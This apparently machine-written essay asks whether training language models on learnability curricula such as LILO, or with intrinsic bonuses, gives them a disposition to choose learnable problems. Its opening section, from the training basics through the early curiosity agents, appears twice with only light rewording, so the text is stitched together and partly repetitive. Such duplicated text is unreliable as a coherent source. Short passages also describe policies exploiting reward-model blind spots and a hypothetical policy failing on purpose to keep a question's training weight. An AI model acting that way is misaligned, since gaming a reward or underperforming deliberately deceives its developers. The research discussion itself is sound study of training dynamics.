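# Do language models trained on a learnability curriculum come to seek learnable problems?

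## What a curriculum changes and what a bonus changes

Developers train large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, in stages. A model first learns to predict the text in a very large body of writing. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers give it problems, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For models that reason through mathematics or code, developers increasingly concentrate this stage on problems the model solves on some attempts but not others. Some also add a bonus to the score for novelty or gathering information.

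Suppose a user gives a trained model three mathematics problems and lets it choose one to work on. The model solves the first on every attempt, the second on about half of its attempts and the third never. Nobody scores the choice or trains the model on the result. During training, the model saw a great many problems like the second, which it could solve only some of the time. Does it therefore tend to pick the second problem? If its training included a bonus for information, does it tend to pick whichever option would reduce its uncertainty most? Part of the answer follows from the mathematics of training. The rest depends on how training shapes the model's habits of choice, and little of that can be derived mathematically.

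### From problem to update

Researchers describe the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible output for each input. In each round of reinforcement learning, the training program draws a problem and the policy generates several answers, say eight. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program subtracts the average reward across these answers from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. It then updates the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

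If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the update pushes the model towards whatever the two right answers did. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) showed that the model therefore learns nothing from such a problem under several widely used algorithms, and the computing time spent on the answers is wasted. This gives developers a reason to prefer problems of middling difficulty, since they want their computing budget to produce updates.

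### Learnability and learning progress

A model's success rate on a problem, p, is the share of its attempts that are right. The problem's learnability is p(1−p), the variance of a result that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the model always or never succeeds. In the update, a share p of the answers is right, each with an advantage of 1−p, and a share 1−p is wrong, each with an advantage of −p. The average absolute advantage is therefore 2p(1−p), twice the learnability.

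Learning progress is the change in success over time. A common form, given in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), is the absolute difference between performance now and performance a fixed interval earlier. Because the difference is absolute, a problem the model is forgetting scores as high as one it is learning at the same rate. Some made-up numbers show how much the two measures can differ.

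| Problem | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Learnability now | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Algebra problem | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | +0.20 |
| Geometry problem | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Adding two small numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that ranks problems by learnability puts the coin flip level with geometry and ahead of algebra, although training can't teach a model to predict a coin flip. Foster and colleagues concede this. A rule that ranks by absolute change puts the coin flip below geometry and algebra, which tie. But measurements of change are noisy. With eight attempts at each of two moments, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 to 0.25 for the first three rows, as large as the changes. Learnability needs measuring at only one moment and reuses answers that the training run generates anyway.

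In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,048 mathematics problems for twenty passes and tracked each problem separately. Among problems that started with similar success rates, some improved steadily, some stayed flat and some got worse. When the researchers trained only on the 41% or so of problems whose curves they classed as learnable, the model matched the accuracy of training on everything in 3.6 times fewer steps, but they could identify those problems only because they had already trained on the whole set. They use "learnability" to mean this response to further training, which is much closer to learning progress than to p(1−p). *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of signal. It scores each set of tasks by the average size of its advantages, then scales that score up or down by the recent trend in rewards,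 because a task can produce large updates without the model getting any better at it.

### The two training objectives

A curriculum is a rule that decides which problems the policy trains on, and when. The program or model that applies the rule is the selector. An intrinsic bonus is an extra reward for novelty, surprise or information, on top of the reward for solving the task. Written side by side, the quantities that training tries to maximise are:

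**Curriculum:** Σᵢ wᵢ · E[ r(qᵢ, a) ]

**Bonus:** Σᵢ uᵢ · E[ r(qᵢ, a) + η · b(qᵢ, a) ]

Here qᵢ is a problem, a is an answer that the policy generates, r is the task reward, and E is the average over the policy's answers. In the curriculum objective, the selector sets the weights wᵢ, for instance in proportion to learnability. In the bonus objective, the weights uᵢ can stay equal throughout, b is the bonus, and η scales it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives the general form of the sum inside the brackets, for an agent that collects rewards step by step.

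Under a curriculum, each answer earns the same reward it would have earned without one. Yu and colleagues write the update as a weighted sum of the updates that the separate tasks would produce, so a weight changes the size of a task's contribution but not its direction. *Actor-Curator* (2026) varies only the selection of problems and keeps the algorithm, the reward model and the way of generating answers fixed.

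The selector usually reads the model's own success rates, so the weights do depend on the model, but the update treats them as constants. An answer that brought a problem back in the next round by lowering the model's success rate on it would earn no credit for doing so. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses a bandit scheduler as its selector, a kind of reinforcement learner that keeps choosing among options according to the reward each has produced. The scheduler's reward is the variance in the model's scores, which for right-or-wrong problems is highest near a 50% success rate. The scheduler is therefore rewarded for seeking learnable problems, while the language model is rewarded for right answers.

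A bonus changes the rewards for individual answers, so it can change which answer gets the highest total. Suppose a model can go straight to the solution for a reward of 1, or look around first and finish with a reward of 0.8. If looking around earns a bonus of 0.6 and η is 0.5, the totals are 1 and 1.1, so training favors looking around. A curriculum weight could not cause this change, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the original task, which is why designers often let η decay or choose bonuses that shrink to zero as the agent's uncertainty disappears.

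The weights a curriculum puts on problems still affect the finished model. They would hardly matter with unlimited capacity and time, since a policy that gives the best possible answer to every problem maximises the weighted sum for any positive weights. But real training stops before reaching such a policy, and all the problems share one set of parameters, so the problems the selector favours affect what the model learns well and possibly how it approaches other things.

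### System, skill and choice

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across situations. Attributing one to a model describes its behaviour and makes no claim about experience. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" in the same sense, also to avoid claims about experience. Learnability-seeking is a disposition to choose problems because they are neither mastered nor hopeless for the chooser. Information-seeking is a disposition to choose actions because they reduce uncertainty, whether as a means to a task or for its own sake. The reason for the choice is part of both definitions, so a model that always picks geometry, and happens to solve half of its geometry problems, has a disposition towards geometry, not learnability. A learnability-seeker would move on to something else if it became excellent at geometry.

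Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The training system favours learnable problems.
- The model is good at them.
- The model chooses them.

The claim that the selector picks learnable problems is true by construction for a curriculum based on learnability. The claim that the trained model is good at learnable problems is odd, because a learnable problem is one the model often gets wrong. A successful curriculum makes the model good at problems that used to be learnable and have since become easy. The claim that the model seeks learnable problems is about its disposition, and neither of the other claims implies it. A climber whose coach sets every route at the limit of their ability may get very strong and still choose the easy wall on a day off.

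In Foster and colleagues' results on a set of grade-school word problems, the model's accuracy on its training problems approached 95%, while its accuracy on unseen problems of the same kind stayed below 60%. If this model were given a free choice and picked new grade-school word problems only because they looked familiar, it would solve a little over half of them. An observer who saw only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the model preferred learnable problems. Distinguishing that preference from a preference for familiar problems takes an experiment designed to do so.

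### The early curiosity agents

The idea of a machine that seeks out what it can learn is much older than language models, and in its original form the machine was rewarded for the seeking. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described an agent with two main parts, a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts their results. In an earlier design, Schmidhuber had rewarded the controller whenever the world model made a bad prediction, on the theory that mistakes show where there is something to learn. That works until the agent meets a random part of the environment, where the predictions are bad forever, so the agent stays there and learns nothing, which is the coin-flip problem again.

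The 1991 design rewarded the controller for the change in the reliability of the world model's predictions instead of for their error, and added any outside reward. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The agent concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve, and the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Schmidhuber later restated the principle in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) as a reward for discovering regularities that make experience more predictable.

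*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a physical robot on a baby's play mat that was rewarded for improving its predictions. The robot sorted its experience into kinds of situation and kept a separate record of prediction errors for each. Its internal reward was the drop in average error within a kind, and at each step it chose the action with the highest expected drop. It began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. The paper contrasts this with a robot rewarded for error alone, which might keep running into a wall because it can never predict the bounce.

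Training directly rewarded these agents for seeking learning progress. They chose what to do, the reward measured how much they learned from it, and training strengthened the choices that scored well.

### What is different about a language model

In the usual arrangement for language models, a selector chooses each problem before the model receives it, and the model is rewarded for its answer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training favours a pattern of cognition to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. A pattern such as "pick the problem I solve half the time" produces no behaviour if the model never picks problems, so on that principle a curriculum doesn't directly train the model to seek learnable ones. A bonus does directly train the model towards whatever is rewarded, at least until the bonus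 fades, so a bonus seems to me the more likely source of a lasting habit.

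## What a curriculum changes and what a bonus changes

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, are first trained to predict text, using a very large body of writing. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For models that reason through mathematics or code, developers increasingly focus this stage on problems the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Some also add a bonus to the score for novelty or for gathering information.

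Suppose a user gives a finished model three mathematics problems and lets it choose one to work on. It always solves the easy problem, solves the medium one about half the time, and never solves the hopeless one. Nobody scores the choice or trains the model on the result. During training, many of the model's problems were of medium difficulty for it at the time. Does it therefore tend to pick the medium problem? And if its training included a bonus for information, does it tend to pick whichever option would reduce its uncertainty most? Part of the answer follows from the mathematics of training. The rest depends on how training produces habits of choice, where the mathematics is of limited help.

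### From problem to update

Researchers describe the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible output for each input. In each round of reinforcement learning, the training program draws a problem and the policy generates several answers, say eight. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then subtracts the average reward on that problem from each answer's reward to get the answer's advantage. Finally, an update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

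If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the update pushes the model towards whatever the two right answers did. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. With several widely used algorithms, the model therefore learns nothing from such a problem, as Foster, Sims and colleagues showed in *LILO* (2025), and the computing time for the eight answers is wasted. Developers prefer problems of middling difficulty purely for their own benefit, because they want useful updates from their computing budget.

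### Learnability and learning progress

A model's success rate on a problem, p, is the share of its attempts that are right. Learnability is p(1−p), the variance of a result that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the model always or never succeeds. In the update, a share p of the answers are right, each with an advantage of 1−p, and the remaining 1−p are wrong, each with an advantage of size p. The average size of an advantage is therefore 2p(1−p), twice the learnability.

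Learning progress is the change in success over time. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes a common form of it: the absolute difference between current performance and performance a fixed interval earlier. Because the difference is absolute, a problem the model is forgetting counts as much as one it is learning. Some made-up numbers show how much the two measures can differ.

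| Problem | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Learnability now | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Algebra problem | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | +0.20 |
| Geometry problem | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Adding two small numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that ranks problems by learnability puts the coin flip level with geometry and ahead of algebra, although training can't teach a model to predict a coin flip. Foster and colleagues concede this. A rule that ranks by absolute change drops the coin flip and ties algebra with geometry, but measured changes are noisy. With eight attempts at each of two moments, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 to 0.25 for all three problems, as large as the changes themselves. Learnability can be measured at a single moment, using answers that the training run already generates.

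The distinction shows up in real training runs. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 2,048 mathematics problems for twenty passes and tracked its success rate on each one. Among problems that started with similar success rates, some improved steadily, some stayed flat and some got worse. Training only on the problems whose curves they classed as learnable, about 41% of the set, took 3.6 times fewer steps to reach the same accuracy as training on all of them. However, they could identify those problems only because they had already trained on the whole set. The paper uses "learnability" to mean how the success rate on a problem responds to further training, which is much closer to learning progress than to p(1−p).

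*PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of signal. It scores each set of tasks by the average size of its advantages, then scales that score up or down by the recent trend in rewards, because a task can produce large updates without the model improving at it.

### The two training objectives

A curriculum is a rule that decides which problems the policy trains on, and when. The program or model that applies the rule is the selector. An intrinsic bonus is an extra reward for novelty, surprise or information, on top of the reward for solving the task. Side by side, the two practices look like this:

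| Practice | What training tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Curriculum | Σᵢ wᵢ · E[ r(qᵢ, a) ] |
| Bonus | Σᵢ uᵢ · E[ r(qᵢ, a) + η · b(qᵢ, a) ] |

qᵢ is a problem, a is an answer from the policy, r is the task reward, and E is the average over the policy's answers. In the curriculum objective, the selector sets the weights wᵢ, for instance in proportion to learnability. In the bonus objective, the weights uᵢ can stay equal throughout, b is the bonus, and η scales it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives the general form of the sum inside the brackets, for an agent that collects rewards step by step.

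Under a curriculum, each answer earns the same reward it would earn without one. In Yu and colleagues' formulation, the update is a weighted sum of the updates that the separate tasks would produce, so a weight changes the size of a task's contribution but not its direction. *Actor-Curator* (2026) varies only the selection of problems and keeps the algorithm, the reward model and the way of generating answers fixed.

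The weights do depend on the model, because the selector usually uses the model's own success rates. But the update treats the weights as constants, so an answer earns no credit for lowering the model's success rate on a problem and thereby bringing that problem back in the next round. In *Manifold Bandits* (2026), the selector is itself a learner, a bandit scheduler that chooses among options based on the rewards each has produced. Its reward is the variance in the model's scores, which for right-or-wrong problems is highest near a 50% success rate. The scheduler is therefore rewarded for seeking learnable problems, while the language model is rewarded for right answers.

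A bonus can change which answer earns the most reward. Suppose a model can go straight to the solution for a reward of 1, or look around first and finish with a reward of 0.8. If looking around earns a bonus of 0.6, scaled by η = 0.5, its total rises to 1.1, and training pushes the model to look around. A curriculum weight could not do this, because it multiplies both totals by the same amount. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the original task, which is why designers may let η decay or choose bonuses that shrink to zero as the agent's uncertainty disappears.

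The weights still affect the finished model. They would hardly matter with unlimited capacity and training time, because a policy that gives the best possible answer to every problem maximises the weighted sum for any positive weights. But real training stops well short of that, and all the problems share one set of parameters, so the problems the selector weights most heavily affect what the model learns well and possibly how it approaches other problems.

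### System, skill and choice

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across situations. Saying that a model has one describes its behaviour and makes no claim about experience. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use "preference" in the same sense for the same reason. Learnability-seeking is a disposition to choose problems because they are neither mastered nor hopeless for the chooser. Information-seeking is a disposition to choose actions because they reduce uncertainty, whether as a means to a task or for its own sake. Both definitions depend on why the choice is made. A model that always picks geometry, and happens to solve half of its geometry problems, has a disposition towards geometry. A learnability-seeker would move on to something else once it became excellent at geometry.

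Whether the training system favours learnable problems, whether the model is good at them, and whether the model chooses them are three separate questions. A curriculum based on learnability favours learnable problems by construction. The model, however, often gets learnable problems wrong by definition, so a successful curriculum makes it good at problems that used to be learnable and have since become easy. Neither the curriculum's selection rule nor the model's skill implies that the model will choose learnable problems itself. Similarly, a climber whose coach sets every route at the limit of their ability may become very strong and still choose easy routes when climbing alone.

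A result from Foster and colleagues shows how a preference for familiar problems could be mistaken for learnability-seeking. On a set of grade-school word problems, the model's accuracy approached 95% on its training problems but stayed below 60% on unseen problems of the same kind. If this model, given a free choice, picked new grade-school word problems simply because they resembled its training set, it would solve a little over half of them. An observer who saw only the success rates would conclude that the model was seeking learnable problems. Distinguishing the two explanations takes an experiment designed for that purpose.

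### The early curiosity agents

The idea of a machine that seeks out what it can learn is much older than language models, and the original version rewarded the machine for the seeking itself. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described an agent with a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts their results. An earlier design of Schmidhuber's had rewarded the controller whenever the world model made a bad prediction, on the theory that mistakes show where there is something to learn. That works until the agent meets a random part of the environment, where predictions never improve, so the agent stays there and learns nothing, as in the coin-flip problem.

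The 1991 design rewarded the controller for changes in the reliability of the world model's predictions instead of for prediction error, in addition to any outside reward. In an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The agent concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve. Schmidhuber later restated the principle in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) as a reward for discovering regularities that make experience more predictable.

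Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put a version of this into a physical robot on a baby's play mat. The robot sorted its experience into kinds of situation and kept a separate record of prediction errors for each kind. Its internal reward was the drop in average error within a kind, and at each step it chose the action with the highest expected drop. It began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. By contrast, the researchers say, a robot rewarded only for error might keep running at a wall because it can never predict the bounce.

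These agents chose what to do and were rewarded for what they learned from it, so there is no need to ask whether they inherited a disposition to seek learning progress.

### What is different about a language model

When a language model is trained on a curriculum, the selector usually chooses each problem before the model receives it, and the model is rewarded for its answer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* rests on the principle that training favours a pattern of cognition to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. A pattern such as "pick the problem I solve half the time" produces no behaviour in a run where the model never picks, so on that principle a curriculum puts no direct pressure on the model to seek learnable problems. A bonus directly reinforces whatever it rewards, at least until the bonus fades,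 so it is more likely to create a lasting habit.

A finished model also differs from the play-mat robot because its weights are normally fixed in use, so it no longer learns. Apart from what it picks up within a single conversation, its success rates do not change, and its learning progress on every problem is zero. Learnability, p(1−p), can still be above zero because it depends only on the current success rate p. A model could in principle keep picking problems it solves about half the time after it has stopped learning from them.

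A curriculum might still affect a model's choice of problems indirectly, since the selection of training problems changes more than accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares the effects of training on single easy, medium and hard problems, using reinforcement learning with checkable answers (RLVR). It found that medium problems strengthened internal features for carrying out a procedure, such as expanding, substituting and simplifying, while hard problems suppressed those features and strengthened others. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models practised two copying tasks. Those that started with an uneven mixture, which gradually evened out, later responded more selectively to refusal training than those given an even mixture throughout. These results concern how a model reasons and how it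 responds to further training, not which problems it chooses.

The text a model first learned from may influence its preferences as much as any later training. Oudeyer and colleagues were partly inspired by psychologists who held that people find activities most rewarding when the challenge is neither too easy nor too hard. That idea is common in human writing, and a model might act on it without a curriculum. This is conjecture, but the possibility means that a finished model's choice of a moderately difficult problem would not be enough to show that its curriculum was the cause. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with other preferences. They found that twenty models had stable preferences among tasks, and many of these preferences were hard to explain by what developers had rewarded. Without access to the models from before the later training, they could not test which stage the preferences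 came from.

A direct experiment would train two copies of one model with the same reward but different problem selectors, then let each copy choose problems. Foster et al. and Yu et al. each ran the training part and measured accuracy, but nobody appears to have published results on which problems the trained models choose.

In some newer methods, the selector and the model are less clearly separate. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points to self-play work in which task generators and solvers are trained together with objectives that favour moderate difficulty. When the generator is itself a language model, it is rewarded for its choice of problems, as the 1991 controller was, so the argument that training puts no direct pressure on choice no longer holds.

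## LILO: training on problems the model sometimes solves

LILO ("Learnability Improves LLMs Optimally") is Foster and colleagues' method for using p(1−p) to choose which questions a model trains on. It leaves the reward unchanged, so it is a clear example of a curriculum without a bonus.

### One round of selection

Before each update, the training program randomly draws four times as many questions as it needs. In Foster and colleagues' runs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it draws 256 questions for a batch of 64. The model attempts each question eight times, and a checker marks the 2,048 answers. The program scores each question by p̂(1−p̂), where p̂ is the fraction of the eight attempts that were correct, and keeps the 64 highest-scoring questions. It updates the model on the 512 existing answers to those questions and discards the other 1,536.

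| Right answers out of 8 | p̂ | Score p̂(1−p̂) | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.109 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A question the model answers correctly in seven of eight attempts scores 0.109, the same as one it answers correctly only once, so LILO scores questions the model rarely solves the same as ones it usually solves. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, it will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and the question will then score zero even though it could have been useful for training.

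Foster and colleagues tried filling half of each batch from a store of high-scoring questions, which they refreshed every 5, 10 or 50 updates. The model overfitted to the stored questions at all three intervals, and only refreshing at every update prevented this. The favoured questions therefore keep changing. On MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, LILO began with questions that had short worked solutions and gradually added ones with longer solutions.

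### Why the score predicts a useful update

Let J be the model's average reward. A small update of size β along the gradient ∇J, the direction in parameter space that raises J fastest, raises J by about β‖∇J‖². A longer gradient therefore means more improvement. Foster and colleagues' theorem puts a ceiling on that length. For one question with right-or-wrong rewards it comes to

‖∇J‖² ≤ S · p(1−p)

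where S is the average squared length of ∇ log π(a|q), the vector that points towards parameters under which answer a to question q is more likely.

In the proof, the gradient is the average, over the model's answers, of each answer's vector times its advantage. The squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths, so the gradient's squared length is at most the average of squared vector length times squared advantage. To split this average into S and the variance of the reward, Foster and colleagues assume that the two factors are uncorrelated. This means that answers much better or worse than usual must not have systematically longer or shorter vectors than other answers.

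They checked this assumption. PPO trains a second network to estimate, token by token, how likely an answer is to end up right, and VinePPO estimates the same thing by sampling new completions from partway through the answer. For these two algorithms, the correlation was 0.036 on GSM8K, a set of 8,000 grade-school word problems, and 0.013 on MATH, neither distinguishable from zero. For RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the other answers, it was about −0.02 on both sets. This is tiny but statistically significant, so the assumption holds only approximately for RLOO.

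High learnability leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. Across questions, learnability correlated with the squared length of the gradient at 0.71 on MATH but 0.38 on GSM8K, for both PPO and VinePPO. When Foster and colleagues applied LILO to Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning, they found plenty of questions with high learnability, but accuracy barely moved.

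GRPO, another widely used algorithm, is the exception. It divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1−p)), and in Foster and colleagues' bound this division cancels the learnability factor completely. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, reach a different result for the same algorithm, because they compute the gradient itself before bounding it:

‖∇J‖ = √(p(1−p)) · ‖m₁ − m₀‖

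Here m₁ is the average of ∇ log π(a|q) over right answers and m₀ is the average over wrong ones. The two results are compatible because Foster and colleagues' bound averages the squared length of each answer's contribution to the gradient, while the true gradient's length is measured after the contributions are averaged. Under GRPO, a rare right answer gets a very large advantage, which keeps the average in the bound up. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the factor in front is p(1−p). At a success rate of 5%, the factor is 19% of its peak without the division and 44% with it, so the division weakens the case for questions with middling success rates but doesn't remove it. Foster and colleagues add that several teams replicating DeepSeek's R1-Zero model got better results without the division.

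### What the curriculum gained

Foster and colleagues ran each algorithm with and without LILO, on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Final test accuracy, plain | Final test accuracy, with LILO | Fewer steps to reach the plain run's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
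| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K, a mixed set of 57,000 questions | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

These gains of two or three points are large relative to what the training itself achieved. PPO on MATH added 2.1 points to the starting model, and PPO with LILO added 4.8. The extra sampling lengthened a round of PPO from 220 seconds to 280, so the 2.5-fold reduction in steps cut training time by about half. Training on all the sampled answers, four times as many, could rival LILO's accuracy, but far more slowly.

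### What earns the reward

All the policy does in these runs is answer questions. For a batch B, the update (leaving aside the clipping that the algorithms add for stability) is proportional to

Σ over q in B, Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | q)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of the i-th answer. Every term moves the probability of an answer given a question. No term contains the probability of picking q, because the policy never picked it. The pool, the scores and the rejected questions never enter its input.

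LILO scores and trains on the same eight attempts. Selecting questions by their results can change the size of a question's expected contribution to the update, but not its direction. If k of the eight attempts are right, the expected contribution is k(8−k)/8 times (m₁ − m₀), and k(8−k)/8 is never negative.

The update also ignores the policy's influence on which questions come next. If training counted that influence, with weights w = p(1−p), the gradient would have two parts:

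∇ Σ w·p = Σ w·∇p + Σ p·∇w

LILO uses only the first sum. Adding the second would make the training objective p²(1−p), which peaks at p = 2/3. The policy would then improve until it solved two thirds of its attempts at each question and stay there, failing the rest to preserve the question's weight. This would be an incentive to influence which problems arrive, not a disposition to pick them, and LILO does not create that incentive.

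Leaving out such a term isn't always harmless. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training in which a policy learns from a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's outputs. The standard method omits the term for the policy's effect on the future reward model. The policy then drifts into low-quality outputs that exploit the reward model's blind spots, and the feedback reinforces the errors. A feedback loop can therefore do damage even when the policy has no incentive to steer it. LILO's loop is less risky because the checker stays fixed and only the choice of questions changes.

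The weights don't change the best policy either, since Σ w·p peaks when every p is 1. Near that point, learnable questions become scarce. As training accuracy on GSM8K approached 95%, a pool four times the batch size no longer reliably contained enough of them, and Foster and colleagues had to double the pool.

### Selectors that learn to choose

Some part of a training system may well learn to recognise learnable problems. Mahrooghi and colleagues wanted to train on OpenMathReasoning, which has more than three million problems, and attempting each candidate eight times before choosing takes a lot of compute. They use a second, smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the selector. It predicts the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1−p)), from the text of a question before the main model attempts it. The program usually picks the question with the highest prediction from a random pool, and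 otherwise picks one at random. The main model then attempts the question sixteen times, which gives the observed standard deviation, and the selector trains on recent pairs of questions and observed values.

On five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, LILO raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points over plain GRPO after the same number of steps. An earlier method, which predicts the model's success rate on each question and picks questions near a target rate, ended with lower accuracy than plain GRPO on four of the five models.

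Like *Manifold Bandits*, *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit, but this one chooses among categories of problem, such as difficulty levels. After each update, every category in the batch receives a reward equal to the average absolute advantage of its answers. Under GRPO this equals 2√(p(1−p)), which is highest at p = 0.5. The bandit keeps a running average of each category's rewards and samples categories with higher averages more often.

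On puzzles harder than any in training, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 54.2% on Countdown, an arithmetic game, and 38.1% on a pattern-completion task, compared with 47.9% and 31.3% for a model trained in random order. With a 7-billion-parameter model, random order gave slightly better results on both tasks, though bandit training still gave better results on hard logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

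The selector network and the bandit store what they learn about finding learnable problems outside the language model's parameters, so the model doesn't acquire it. Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ because they reward the solving model itself for its choice of problem.

An ordinary curriculum may still shift the model's choices indirectly, because the same parameters produce both its answers and its reply when a user asks which of three problems it would like. This might happen in four ways.

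### Habits formed on middling problems

The difficulty of a model's training problems affects how long it reasons. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a reward of −0.5 for every failure. Its answers kept getting longer because PPO averages the loss over an answer's tokens. With common settings, a wrong answer ten times as long gets roughly a tenth of the penalty per token. When answers are right, the same averaging favours shorter ones. Fatemi and colleagues therefore add a second phase of training on problems the model sometimes solves, which shortens its reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy.

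Problems that are too easy can also harm training. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on questions it solved seven or eight times out of eight. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell below that of the untrained model, suggesting that its attempts had become more alike. Training on the hardest questions preserved variety but was slow. *QuestA* therefore adds part of the solution to hard questions as a hint, which makes them moderately difficult without changing the reward.

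On the hardest problems, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* documents rare successes that came from shortcuts, such as answering a geometry problem with a number and no working. Training amplified these shortcuts, and some models ended up worse than they started.

A model trained on problems it sometimes solves probably writes more concisely, varies its attempts more and shows its working. Under LILO, every question used in an update has at least one right answer among its eight attempts, so the model never learns from its attempts at hopeless problems. It may therefore keep at such problems longer, which is a guess but could be tested.

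All of these habits concern a problem the model has already been given. The closest the model comes to choosing what to work on is in a long answer, where it decides which approaches to try and which to drop. Training rewards correct final answers, so it favours the approach most likely to work over one that works half the time.

### From doing a task well to choosing it

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and afterwards it also chose more selfishly in tasks outside its training, including one about dividing money with another player. That training rewarded a kind of choice, and the model then made more choices of that kind. A curriculum rewards solving problems, so a preference for certain problems would require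 a further step from solving them to choosing them.

A model might take that step by choosing problems it expects to solve. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models tasks on which failure was penalized. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but all the estimates were too high. A model that chooses this way prefers easy problems to learnable ones, but overconfidence could lead it to choose problems of middling difficulty by mistake. If it estimates a 90% chance of success on a problem it solves half the time, it will accept the problem and appear to be seeking learnability. Asking the model for its estimate before it chooses would distinguish this mistake from learnability-seeking.

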